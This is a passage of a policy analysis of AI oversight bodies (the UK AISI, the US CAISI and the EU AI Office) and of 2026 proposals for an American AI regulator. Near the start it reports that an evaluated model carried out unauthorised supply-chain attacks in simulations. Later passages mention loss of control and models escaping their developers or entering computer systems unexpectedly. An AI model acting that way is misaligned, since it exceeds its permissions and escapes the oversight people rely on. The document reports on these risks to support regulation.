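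AISI therefore lost little in the end, but only because a foreign government reversed its decision. A British law requiring access would help with models that companies want to sell in Britain. It probably would not have given AISI access to Mythos 5.1, because a company can avoid such a law by keeping a model out of the country.

Voluntary access also gives AISI a reason to stay on good terms with the companies. In a June 2026 debate, covered in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, the government said that AISI had early access because developers respected it. That respect suggests AISI is competent, but a tester that companies can shut out may hesitate to publish findings that embarrass them. There is some evidence that AISI does not hesitate much, though outsiders cannot tell what it has chosen not to publish. Less than a month after Astra's release, AISI reported that the model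 carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models had.

Burnham's government also abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had housed AISI. Computer Weekly reports that Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, warned that a new department would take 12 months to get going, which is as long as three generations of frontier models.

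### An American office that politicians bypass

CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute, which the Trump administration renamed and reorganised in 2025. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency. Transformer describes CAISI's staff as some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. They include Paul Christiano, who used to lead work on model alignment at OpenAI.

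In 2025 the American office's work included comparing leading Chinese and American models. Mahmood lists 15 tasks that the White House gave it in that year's AI Action Plan, from testing models for dangerous biological knowledge to helping organise a hackathon. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had already given it several others. This is a lot of work for 20 to 30 people, and no law sets priorities among these tasks.

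In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, as CAISI's director. According to Transformer, the White House removed him after four days. MeriTalk, citing the Washington Post, reported that officials had asked him to resign once they realised he had worked for Anthropic, which was then in a dispute with the administration. A Commerce Department official, however, told Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, that the department had decided to go in another direction. Her sources said it had picked someone else while Burns was still completing the paperwork to start.

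The accounts differ on whether Burns had started the job and who decided to replace him, but in all of them he was the government's choice and was gone within days. An ordinary conflict-of-interest rule would have kept him out of decisions about Anthropic and let him run the rest of the office. If the Post is right, officials instead disqualified him for having worked at a company the president disliked, which is political interference even if the president was legally free to do it.

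His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's science office. Fall resigned in July after three months, and the administration did not say why, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*), becoming the third person to lead CAISI in about three months.

The administration also limited what CAISI could tell the public. In May the Commerce Department removed a web page about testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI without explaining why. Transformer reports that in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. In July AISI published a joint assessment with CAISI of the Chinese model Kimi K3, so the ban was either incomplete or short. Publishing that assessment was less likely to embarrass an American company or the White House, because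 it covered a foreign competitor's model.

CAISI's treatment mattered most in June 2026, when the government used export controls, which restrict who can share sensitive technology with foreigners, against Anthropic. The order stopped Anthropic from releasing its most advanced models, Mythos and Fable, to any foreign national, and the models went offline. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* reports that the restrictions lasted nearly three weeks, until Lutnick lifted them and said Anthropic had addressed the government's safety concerns.

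CAISI seems to have tested the model a few days before it went offline, and Fall received a briefing on what it could do, but Transformer concludes that the tests had little influence. The order formally came from the Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, but it resulted from a struggle among people with influence over the president. They included David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser; Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary; Susie Wiles, the chief of staff; and several business leaders. Bessent and Wiles later pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access. CAISI also had only a marginal role in the decisions to delay and then approve OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

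Elected leaders are entitled to decide export policy, and they may have had intelligence that CAISI lacked. But CAISI had published no assessment, so nobody outside the government could check whether the danger justified the order or tell what had changed when Lutnick lifted it. The FDA's leaders can also overrule its reviewers, as they in effect did over Aduhelm, but the reviewers' objections were on record and hospitals could read them.

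The episode also shows that a government can act quickly without being dynamic in a useful way. The government blocked two models and lifted the block in less than a month. An adaptive regulator would have based both decisions on test results, so that Anthropic and its competitors knew what they had to fix.

### What the European office can demand

The European AI Office has far more formal power. The AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Every provider must document its model and have a policy for complying with copyright law. The law presumes that a model has "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetical operations. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

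The AI Office's enforcement starts with a binding request for information, which neither AISI nor CAISI can issue. The AI Office must explain the request's purpose and set a deadline, and the Commission can fine a company that fails to reply or gives a misleading answer. If the Boeing engineers' simulator results had been an AI company's test results, the AI Office could have asked for them, provided it knew enough to ask the right question.

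If the answers are not enough, the Office can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do it, and can demand access to the model's source code. The Commission can then require the company to reduce a risk, restrict the model or withdraw it. The highest fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, whereas Illinois would fine it at most $3 million for a repeated violation of its new law. The company can challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice.

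These powers have gaps. They cover only models that companies put on the European market, so a developer can avoid them by keeping a dangerous model for internal use or offering it only to American customers. Unlike drug makers, AI companies do not need approval before release. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, and most of those models will be obsolete by then.

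The Office needs more technical staff to use its powers well. The Commission's pay and hiring rules make them hard to recruit. EU institutions also normally hire only citizens of member states, which excludes most people who work at American and British laboratories. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of outside help in testing for dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control, but the Office's own staff must still be able to check the contractors' work.

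The AI Act also creates a scientific panel to advise the Office, made up of experts who must be independent of AI providers. In June 2025 the Commission set out to recruit 60 members. If the panel believes that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, it can send the Office a "qualified alert", which gives the Office grounds to investigate. This is a useful protection when officials would rather not know about a risk, as seemed to be the case with Japan's nuclear regulator and tsunamis. But the Office may decline to act on an alert.

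### Lobbying over the code of practice

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models are brief, so the Commission asked independent experts to write a code of practice that explains how to meet them. Thirteen chairs and vice-chairs, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, ran the process, and about 1,000 people and organisations took part. Signing is voluntary. A company that signs can use the code to show that it complies with the Act, and the Office will focus on whether it follows the code.

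Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, argued in April 2025 that the process favoured large technology companies. Model developers got their own workshops with the chairs, while most other participants had to submit written comments or vote on questions in very large online meetings. The American government pressed the Commission to change the code. The code was due in May, but the Commission published it in July.

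Companies' access is much easier to show than its effect on the code. Early drafts listed large-scale discrimination among the risks that every signatory had to assess. The final list has four risks: cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Companies had wanted a shorter list, but so had some independent experts, who thought that discrimination needed different tests and laws. The final code also kept a requirement, which industry disliked, for outside evaluators to test the riskiest models. A company is exempt if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe or if it cannot find a qualified evaluator.

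Lobbying seems to have weakened the code in places, but the evidence falls well short of Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the code. If companies had captured it, xAI and Meta would probably have signed it in full too, but xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused altogether.

The chairs had good reason to consult developers, who know things about their models that nobody else does. But the Commission could have given academics and campaigners the same kind of meetings. It could also have published the chairs' reasons for each important change between drafts, which would have made it easier to tell whether the change resulted from a good argument or from lobbying.

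### How well the hypothesis holds

AISI comes closest to being both dynamic and competent, and CAISI's staff could probably be both if they had more money and their superiors used their work. Speed and skill do not seem to conflict in these two offices, because people who understand models well can write a new test in weeks, while an office without such people has to commission one. The AI Office can act only through slow legal steps. These steps make its decisions fairer and easier to defend, but it too would move faster if it had more people who could judge a company's answers.

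The hypothesis works less well for incorruptibility, because none of the offices is securely incorruptible. No public evidence suggests that officials at any of them take bribes, but AISI has to keep the companies' goodwill, and CAISI's leaders serve at the pleasure of a White House that quarrels with some companies and courts others. The AI Office has the best legal protection, but it belongs to the Commission, a political body that also negotiates trade with the United States.

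Their common weakness is that all three sit inside organisations that promote AI. The AI Office itself runs programmes to help European companies develop and use the technology. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, whose mission is economic growth, and Lutnick's instructions to it include defending American companies against unnecessary foreign regulation, which is hard to reconcile with impartial testing. AISI's parent department was responsible for growing Britain's technology industry, and British ministers still hope that a reputation for safe AI will attract investment. Japan's nuclear regulator and America's offshore drilling agency had similar dual mandates. The AI offices are too new for anyone to know whether theirs will do the same damage, but the resemblance is a good reason to separate testing from promotion before there is an accident.

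The three qualities also do not include legal power. Even if AISI were perfectly honest and expert, a company could still refuse to give it access to a model. The AI Office can demand almost any document, but it may not have enough staff to understand the documents it receives.

### Competing with the laboratories for staff

Mahmood reports that the median software engineer at AI companies earns more than $500,000 a year. Most American federal salaries are capped at $195,200. Bonuses can raise the total to $250,600, and the federal personnel office can approve more for a few critical posts, but it rarely does so on a scale that would matter here. An engineer earning the median would therefore take a pay cut of at least half to join the government.

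AISI has advertised technical jobs paying about £65,000 to £145,000, using an allowance that can more than double the basic civil service salary. The top rate is about $195,000, almost the same as the usual American pay limit. The limit alone therefore cannot explain why AISI has more than 100 technical staff and CAISI has no more than 30 people. Laboratories in London generally pay less than those in San Francisco, which helps AISI recruit, but the total budget probably matters more. Paying a hundred researchers $195,200 each would cost CAISI $19.5 million, more than its entire budget, which also covers computing.

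Slow hiring is less of an obstacle for these jobs than it used to be, because until 2028 the federal government can appoint AI specialists directly, without most of its usual ranking procedures. Mahmood thinks finding people willing to come is harder than selecting them. AISI's recruits accept lower pay for a chance to examine unreleased models and advise ministers, which few other employers can offer. CAISI could offer much the same, but its work has had little effect on recent decisions, and Burns's removal gives people at Anthropic a reason not to apply.

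The evidence from Mexico suggests that higher salaries would attract better applicants. They would not ensure loyalty, because the best applicants often come from the companies they will test. AISI's chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and its chief technology officer led OpenAI's governance team. People with this experience know where a model's weaknesses are likely to be and when to doubt a company's explanation. Some also have friends at these companies and may own shares in them.

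Share ownership is the easiest of these problems to regulate. American officials may not work on a matter that would affect their own financial interests, so they have to sell the asset or stay out. The law exempts small holdings in publicly traded companies but not shares in a private laboratory. This rule protects the public but strongly deters applicants. A researcher who gives up $2 million in shares loses the equivalent of more than ten years' pay at the usual federal limit. Britain used a similar remedy in 2023, when Ian Hogarth, an investor who now chairs AISI, agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that build large AI models.

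Recusal, or staying out of a matter, is easier for the official but hard for a small office. With more than 100 technical staff, AISI can assign a former OpenAI researcher to test Google's model and find someone else for OpenAI's. CAISI may have only one or two people who understand a given danger. If they all came from the company whose model was being tested, the office would have to choose between an inexperienced tester and a conflicted one. A larger staff makes it easier to be strict about conflicts, which is a stronger argument for a bigger budget than the number of tests alone.

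Mahmood suggests a reserve of technologists who would keep their private jobs and work for the government for up to 130 days a year. He has mainly the military in mind, where reservists could help install software. A reserve would be a bad way to staff a testing office, because reservists would return to the tested company, or to its rival, with knowledge of unreleased models. Federal rules also let universities and non-profit organisations lend staff and share the cost, which is safer as long as the lender does not depend on AI companies for funding.

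Rules about future jobs are weaker. American law bars officials from handling matters that involve a company they are negotiating with for a job. Former British officials may need permission to take some jobs for up to two years after leaving, and former EU officials must report new jobs for the same period. None of these rules deals with the patent examiners' problem, in which an official favours a firm she only hopes to join.

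Britain has already had a related dispute at ARIA, a public agency that funds advanced research, much of it on AI. Its chair, Matt Clifford, who had advised the prime minister on AI, took a global lobbying role at Anthropic and intended to remain at ARIA. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, called this a clear conflict of interest and asked ministers whether any conflict would be too serious for recusal to solve. Recusal probably would not have solved this one, since Clifford would have had to avoid a large share of ARIA's business.

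Another problem for the AI Office is that many of its technical staff are on contracts that can last at most six years. Even those who want to stay will then need another job, and the companies they have been investigating are among the most likely to offer one. The Commission could reduce this pressure by giving its best testers permanent posts.

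## Proposals for an American AI regulator

CAISI can test an AI model but cannot stop its release. The officials who forced two models offline in June 2026 published no test results to justify it. That year, several people proposed a permanent American body that could judge a model and act on the result. By early December, Congress had not created one, and the White House was relying on promises from six companies.

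Most of the proposals copy an existing regulator. That regulator's record is useful evidence about a proposal only if AI shares the conditions the regulator depended on. The FAA, for example, oversees a product that engineers know how to measure and that changes slowly, and everybody notices when an airliner crashes.

### Amodei's aviation-style agency

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) argues that frontier models, like aircraft, should have to pass technical tests, and that the government should block or reverse the release of any that fail. He had earlier supported laws that only made companies disclose their safety procedures, because nobody yet knew what form the dangers would take. He now thinks the cyber risks are clear enough to justify binding rules.

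Anthropic published a framework with the essay. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the framework covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These developers would publish a risk report at least every six months and hire an independent evaluator. Officials would review the thresholds at least once a year, a form of planned adaptation. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reports that the government could block a model that posed a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", and that fines would depend on a company's global revenue.

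In October Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had privately shown to members of Congress. It would give the government a much narrower power to block models. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the government could stop a model only if it could foresee severe harm in the near future, meaning more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or badly hurt. The harm had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Even then, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge, and no other agency could suspend the model. Companies could pay their own evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

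Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that Anthropic's draft bill could make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today, mainly because of the burden of proof. Frances Kelsey could block thalidomide because the manufacturer had to show that it was safe. Under Anthropic's draft, an official with similar doubts would have to prove the danger to a judge. However, involving a court would make it harder for a president to use the power against a company he disliked. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that Anthropic promised to revise the draft.

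On 30 November, Amodei (2026) set out five principles for a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a pace of development that safety work can match. One possible speed limit is a 60-to-90-day wait before a company uses a powerful new model to build its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait. Amodei also now wants states to be free to pass stricter laws in most areas.

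The embedded evaluators are the most promising of these ideas because they address what went wrong with the 737 MAX. An outsider who had the same access as the FAA's representatives at Boeing, but wasn't paid by Boeing, could have reported the alarming simulator test. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that companies, which have trade secrets to protect, are yet giving evaluators everything an employee can see.

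The rest of the comparison with aviation is weaker. The FAA can require that a catastrophic failure happen no more than once in a billion flight hours because engineers can test parts and airlines log their flights. Nobody can yet give a comparable figure for an AI model. Aircraft also stay in service for decades, so a fix after one crash protects passengers for years, whereas AI companies replace their models within months. Investigators can recover an aircraft's wreckage, but a criminal who plans an attack with a model's help may leave no evidence of having used it.

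### Hassabis's standards body

Hassabis wants a private body like FINRA under federal oversight, with independent technical experts and open-source developers on its board. The body would choose a set of benchmarks, and any model that scored high enough would count as a frontier model. This is better than a threshold based on computing power, which becomes outdated as developers learn to build equally capable models with less of it.

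At first, companies would voluntarily submit their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. The regulator could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories if the danger became serious enough.

Hassabis's proposal has attracted more support from industry than most. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, all praised it. Altman also proposed an international forum, like the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would certify countries as well as companies. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by mid-July the White House was reviewing a plan that the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had helped develop and that was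 similar to Hassabis's.

Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) point out in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* that the comparison with FINRA is incomplete, because FINRA enforces securities laws that Congress passed over nearly a century and the SEC approves its rules. AI has no equivalent body of law and no equivalent of the SEC. The Alpine Securities case suggests that the lack of an agency would also matter in court, because a private body would probably need a public agency to review its decision before it could bar a model from the market.

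Another difference is that FINRA has thousands of members, so most contribute a tiny share of its income. If six AI companies paid equal shares, each would provide about 17 per cent of the standards body's budget, slightly more than Washington Mutual's share of the Office of Thrift Supervision's. AI companies would have no other body to join once membership became compulsory, but any of them could leave during the voluntary period.

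FINRA also learns where to look from a steady supply of complaints by customers who have lost money. A body whose main job is to prevent a rare catastrophe will get few such warnings.

### Sunstein's commission

*The AI Regulatory Commission* (Sunstein, 2026) proposes a public commission with five members. Cass Sunstein, a law professor who ran the White House's regulatory review office under President Obama, argues that a group deliberates better than a single head and represents more views. The commission could investigate companies, demand regular reports, write rules and impose fines. It could also issue emergency orders against imminent or catastrophic threats, probably subject to court review. Sunstein has not decided whether it should license models or be funded by AI companies, and he calls all his suggestions tentative.

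His first example of an existing regulator is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Congress successfully separated it from the promotion of nuclear power, but its reviews have been far too slow for AI. If companies produce three generations of frontier models a year, as Lord Tarassenko assumed, they would produce four during a single review, even under the NRC's new 18-month limit for licensing a reactor. A reactor can run for 60 years, so its owner has decades to recover the cost of a delay, while an AI company may have only a few months before a competitor's model replaces its own.

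Emergency orders would avoid much of this delay, since companies could release models without permission unless the commission objected. But the commission would then have to notice the danger in time, as the FDA had to before 1962. A sensible compromise would require approval only for models that reach a stated level of dangerous ability, and rely on reports and emergency orders for the rest.

### Ramzanali and Lenhart's wider agency

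Ramzanali and Lenhart object to rules that cover only a few frontier companies. AI models learn from data that websites and data brokers collect, run on cloud computers that a handful of firms own, and reach people through search engines and app stores. Congress never properly regulated those markets. Ramzanali and Lenhart call the result "regulatory debt", by analogy with bad software that programmers patch until it becomes almost impossible to change. They want Congress to create an expert agency that would require safety tests and transparency, encourage competition and protect personal data.

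Unlike the other proposals, this one is not modelled on a single agency. In a June 2026 essay for Persuasion, Fukuyama uses the Interstate Commerce Commission to warn against making an agency too broad. Congress designed the commission for railways, then gave it authority over trucking, which has very different economics. Fukuyama expects AI to need a specialised regulator for the same reason. An agency that covers both data brokers and dangerous models could easily neglect one of them, and its aims may conflict. For instance, promoting competition might mean letting more companies build models that safety officials would rather keep rare.

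A broad agency would also deal with many companies, of which the laboratories would be only a few. Its staff could build careers without expecting to work for a laboratory, and no single industry would dominate the advice it received.

The bigger problem is that making AI safety depend on a reform this large may delay it for decades. Ramzanali and Lenhart's own history of privacy law shows how slow Congress can be. A federal advisory committee recommended a general code for personal data in 1973, and Congress applied its principles to federal agencies the next year. More than 50 years later, Congress still has not applied them to most private companies.

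### Gadinis's standards and auditors

In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (2026), Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis opposes creating a new agency. He argues that AI companies have already built much of what a regulator would demand. Microsoft has internally reviewed more than 1,900 cases of sensitive use since 2019, and it once refused to put live facial recognition on police body cameras. But the companies lack an independent check that they follow their own procedures. Gadinis wants a written standard for frontier laboratories, with auditors to verify that each laboratory meets it.

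Gadinis's model is company accounting. In 1973 professional bodies set up a committee in London to write international accounting standards, and for about 25 years it was a kind of club. The SEC then refused to recognise its standards unless it changed. From 2001 the standard-setters worked full-time, gave up their ties to firms and drew salaries from a foundation. In 2009 a group of public regulators gained a veto over appointments, but no other power. More than 140 jurisdictions now require companies to use the standards.

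This history supports independent standards, but it is a poor argument for doing without an agency. The club took 28 years to become independent, and it did so because the SEC could refuse to recognise its work. No American official has similar power over AI standards, so Gadinis's plan has the same gap as Hassabis's.

A private board also faces political pressure. In 1993 the American accounting board proposed that companies count stock options for their employees as a cost, and technology companies lobbied hard against this. The president could not dismiss the board's members, but senators could threaten to take away its role, and in 1994 the Senate voted 88 to 9 for a resolution urging it to drop the idea. The board gave in and did not make the change until 2004, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom.

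Accounting is easier to audit than AI. Two competent accountants who examine the same invoices should get nearly the same total. An auditor could check whether an AI company had run the tests it promised, but for now she would often struggle to show that they were the right tests.

### Five design questions

| Proposal | Who decides | Who pays | Who tests | Who can block a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
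| Amodei | A federal agency | Developers may pay evaluators, in the October draft | Public agencies or accredited private evaluators | The government; in the October draft, a judge at the Commerce Department's request |
| Hassabis | A private body under federal oversight | Mostly industry | The body, with federal agencies and national laboratories | Nobody at first; later, a model that fails cannot enter the US market |
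| Sunstein | A five-member commission | Possibly AI companies | The commission can investigate and demand reports | The commission, by emergency order and possibly by licence |
| Ramzanali and Lenhart | A new expert agency | Congress would have to decide | The agency enforces rules that require tests | Congress would have to decide |
| Gadinis | An independent standards board | A foundation, if it copies accounting | Companies, with auditors checking | No new federal official |

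In the Council on Foreign Relations article, Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy ask how a new body would deal with independence, national security, legitimacy, access and talent, and measurement. Nguyen was the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, and Tabassi was the chief AI adviser at NIST, CAISI's parent agency.

To protect independence, they would separate writing safety standards from running tests. AI companies would not pay for the standards, but they would help fund testing equipment that every evaluator could use. This would remove the worst conflict of interest in Hassabis's plan while keeping much of the industry's money. The standards would probably depend on public or charitable funds, and Congress can cut public funds.

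An AI regulator would face national security problems that FINRA and the accounting boards never had. A body with early access to every frontier model would be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. It would also have to keep some findings secret, because a full account of how a model could help someone build a biological weapon would be dangerous. A government agency can handle secrets more easily than a private auditor, but secrecy can also hide a bad decision, as it may have done with the June order against Anthropic.

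A body's legitimacy depends partly on what it measures. Nguyen and colleagues expect that people would not trust a body that tested only for the dangers that worry companies and security agencies, and ignored jobs, privacy and inequality. Ramzanali and Lenhart's agency best addresses this concern among the proposals. European and Asian governments would also be reluctant to accept an industry-funded American body as the judge of international standards.

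Companies now grant access to their models one release at a time, under non-disclosure agreements. Amodei's plan would replace this arrangement with a legal right of access. Hassabis's body would have no such right during its voluntary period, but it could pay far more than a federal agency, whose salaries Congress limits. For an office that tests models, higher pay may be the best argument for his design.

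None of the proposals solves the problem of measurement. Models soon get top marks on a benchmark, test reports often leave out how uncertain the results are, and a certificate means little if the company changes the model a month later. Hassabis deals with this best, because the body he proposes would keep revising its tests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes a similar criticism of OpenAI's June plan, saying that it depends on thresholds and assessors that do not exist yet. The evaluator in OpenAI's plan could not block a release either.

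### What the Supreme Court has changed

For 90 years Congress could limit the president's power to dismiss the heads of some agencies. The Federal Trade Commission Act let the president dismiss a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or misconduct, and the Supreme Court upheld that limit in 1935 in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*. President Trump dismissed Commissioner Rebecca Slaughter in March 2025 without citing any of these reasons, and in June 2026 the court ruled for him in *Trump v. Slaughter*.

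Gadinis reads the ruling as putting every federal agency except the Federal Reserve under the president's control. Sunstein thinks there may be other exceptions, but that Congress probably lacks the power to make an AI commission independent. He suggests that the president could publicly promise to dismiss members only for good cause. No court could enforce this promise, so only the embarrassment of breaking it would deter a president from doing so. Trump has already dismissed members of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the National Transportation Safety Board.

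A five-member commission would still offer some protection. To control it, a president may have to dismiss several members in public, and a member who disagrees can publish a dissent, as Akira Ishiwatari did at Japan's nuclear regulator. Congress can also require the staff to publish their test results, except for dangerous details, before anyone blocks or clears a model. Outsiders would then know if the president overruled the testers.

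The court had already limited agencies in another way in 2024, when it overruled *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Under *Chevron*, a 1984 decision, judges accepted an agency's reading of an unclear law if it was reasonable. Judges must now decide for themselves what the law means, although they can still take the agency's expertise into account.

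The Loper Bright case is relevant to embedded evaluators. The law let a fisheries agency put observers on fishing boats, and the agency decided it could also make the owners of herring boats pay for them. The law did not clearly authorize this, and the owners sued. If Congress wants evaluators inside AI companies, it should state plainly who will pay them.

Fukuyama writes in Persuasion that AI changes too quickly for detailed rules in a statute to stay current, so a regulator needs room to use its judgement. But if Congress just bans "unreasonably dangerous" models, a judge will now decide what that phrase means, perhaps years later. Congress can avoid some of this uncertainty by expressly giving the agency power to define a frontier model and update the definition. Courts also still tend to accept an agency's technical findings, such as whether a model can help someone break into a power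 grid. The draft Anthropic circulated avoids vague wording by using exact figures, but an official may find it almost impossible to prove that a model is likely to injure 51 people rather than 49.

### Is the president now a bigger danger than the industry?

Gadinis thinks the laboratories want rules but fear the regulator, because any federal official with power over releases would work for the president. In September, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

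Recent events support this fear. In February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which exposed the Pentagon's contractors to legal risk if they used its models. Fukuyama regards this as political punishment of a company Hegseth considered too "woke". Fukuyama is less critical of the June restrictions, which he thinks came from serious concern among security officials, though he complains that nobody knew who had the authority to decide. The government lifted those restrictions within weeks, after informal negotiations. Ramzanali and Lenhart cite the law professors Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who call this method "presidential regulation" and consider it less transparent, accountable and stable than ordinary law.

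There is more direct evidence of political interference than of AI companies capturing an American agency, partly because there has been no powerful AI agency to capture. But the two dangers overlap. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, built a close relationship with Trump and lobbied for months to sell advanced chips to China. In December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. A company that can persuade the president does not have to separately influence a regulator the president controls. Putting an agency under the president may therefore make it easier for the industry's best-connected companies to get what they want.

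People who prefer a public agency can reply that a body nobody can remove would be worse. Deciding how much risk to accept from AI is a political choice as well as a technical one. Voters can punish a president who chooses badly, but not a private standards board. If the industry funds that board and supplies its experts, the board may drift towards the industry's view for years without anyone being able to correct it. Bostrom has the same worry about a world authority that no rival could replace.

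The reply is convincing about the power to block a model, which affects everyone and could destroy a company, but much less so about testing. The National Transportation Safety Board could criticise the FAA freely for decades, and few people thought this threatened democracy, because the board could not write rules or fine anyone. A tester that publishes its findings needs independence more than supervision. An official who can stop a release should answer to somebody, preferably the courts as well as the president.

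### The White House accord and its deadlines

American oversight of AI is so far mostly voluntary. Mintz's *AI Washington Report July 2026 Edition* (2026) reports that Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, setting up a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models before release. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes it as a four-point plan that depends mainly on independent audits and internal controls. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it.

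On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*) and chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it. Clayton chaired the SEC from 2017 to 2020, so he knows how a public agency supervises FINRA. But an announcement cannot give the force legal powers that Congress has not granted, and its head works for the president.

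Clayton also chairs what news reports call the administration's AI task force, which is apparently the same body. CNA (2026), citing a White House statement, reports that its members met the companies on 3 December and set dates. SpaceX took the place of xAI, which it now owns.

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of their models |
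| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for controls that check whether models enter computer systems in unexpected ways |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for their internal controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent committee of the board meet to review compliance |

Dates are an improvement, because anyone can now see whether a company is late. However, as Faisal (2026) points out in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, there is no penalty for missing them. The order of the deadlines is also odd, because each company is due to hire its auditor a month before it must have the minimum standards that the auditor would presumably check. An early auditor could help to write the standards, but she would then be judging her own work.

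The audits have the same weakness as the old audits in Gujarat, because each company hires its own auditor. The White House statement does not mention random assignment, repeat tests or publication of the results. A board committee may be a better safeguard than it sounds, because directors can be sued if they ignore clear warnings. The committee would help more if the auditor reported directly to it instead of to the managers whose work she checks.

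### The new Congress

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. Lau and colleagues give them at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They would need four Republican senators to end a filibuster, and about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override a Trump veto. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, writes that the White House may not welcome their bills.

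The most developed bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the threshold in Anthropic's framework. As introduced, it would have stopped states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reports. Trahan published a revised outline on 19 November that would allow stricter state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The outline would also expand incident reporting and require audits of AI systems that help build new models. Obernolte has not yet accepted the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

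Other members of Congress want to go much further. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI. Sanders also wants a pause until a new cabinet agency exists, Gadinis reports, while John Thune, the Senate Republican leader, wants an office with the power to block a model's release. Thune's support suggests that some Republicans would accept such a power.

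Democrats have not decided how to organise the work. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker, had not ruled out a special House panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders oppose one because it would take subjects away from their committees. More than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to help write bills and to brief Congress when an AI system fails.

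In *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (2026), Zoë Baird, a former adviser to the commerce secretary, would start with a bipartisan commission that reports within six months. In the meantime, she would require embedded reviewers and government safety reviews. She compares the commission to the one on the attacks of 11 September 2001. Six months is quick for Congress, but long enough for one or two more generations of models.

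If Congress creates an agency in 2027, the president could dismiss its leaders until his term ends in January 2029. Democrats may therefore prefer to start with measures that do not depend on an agency's head, such as published incident reports, protection for whistleblowers and a right to sue. They could add a licensing power later. But if a dangerous model appeared before then, the government would have to improvise again, as it did in June.
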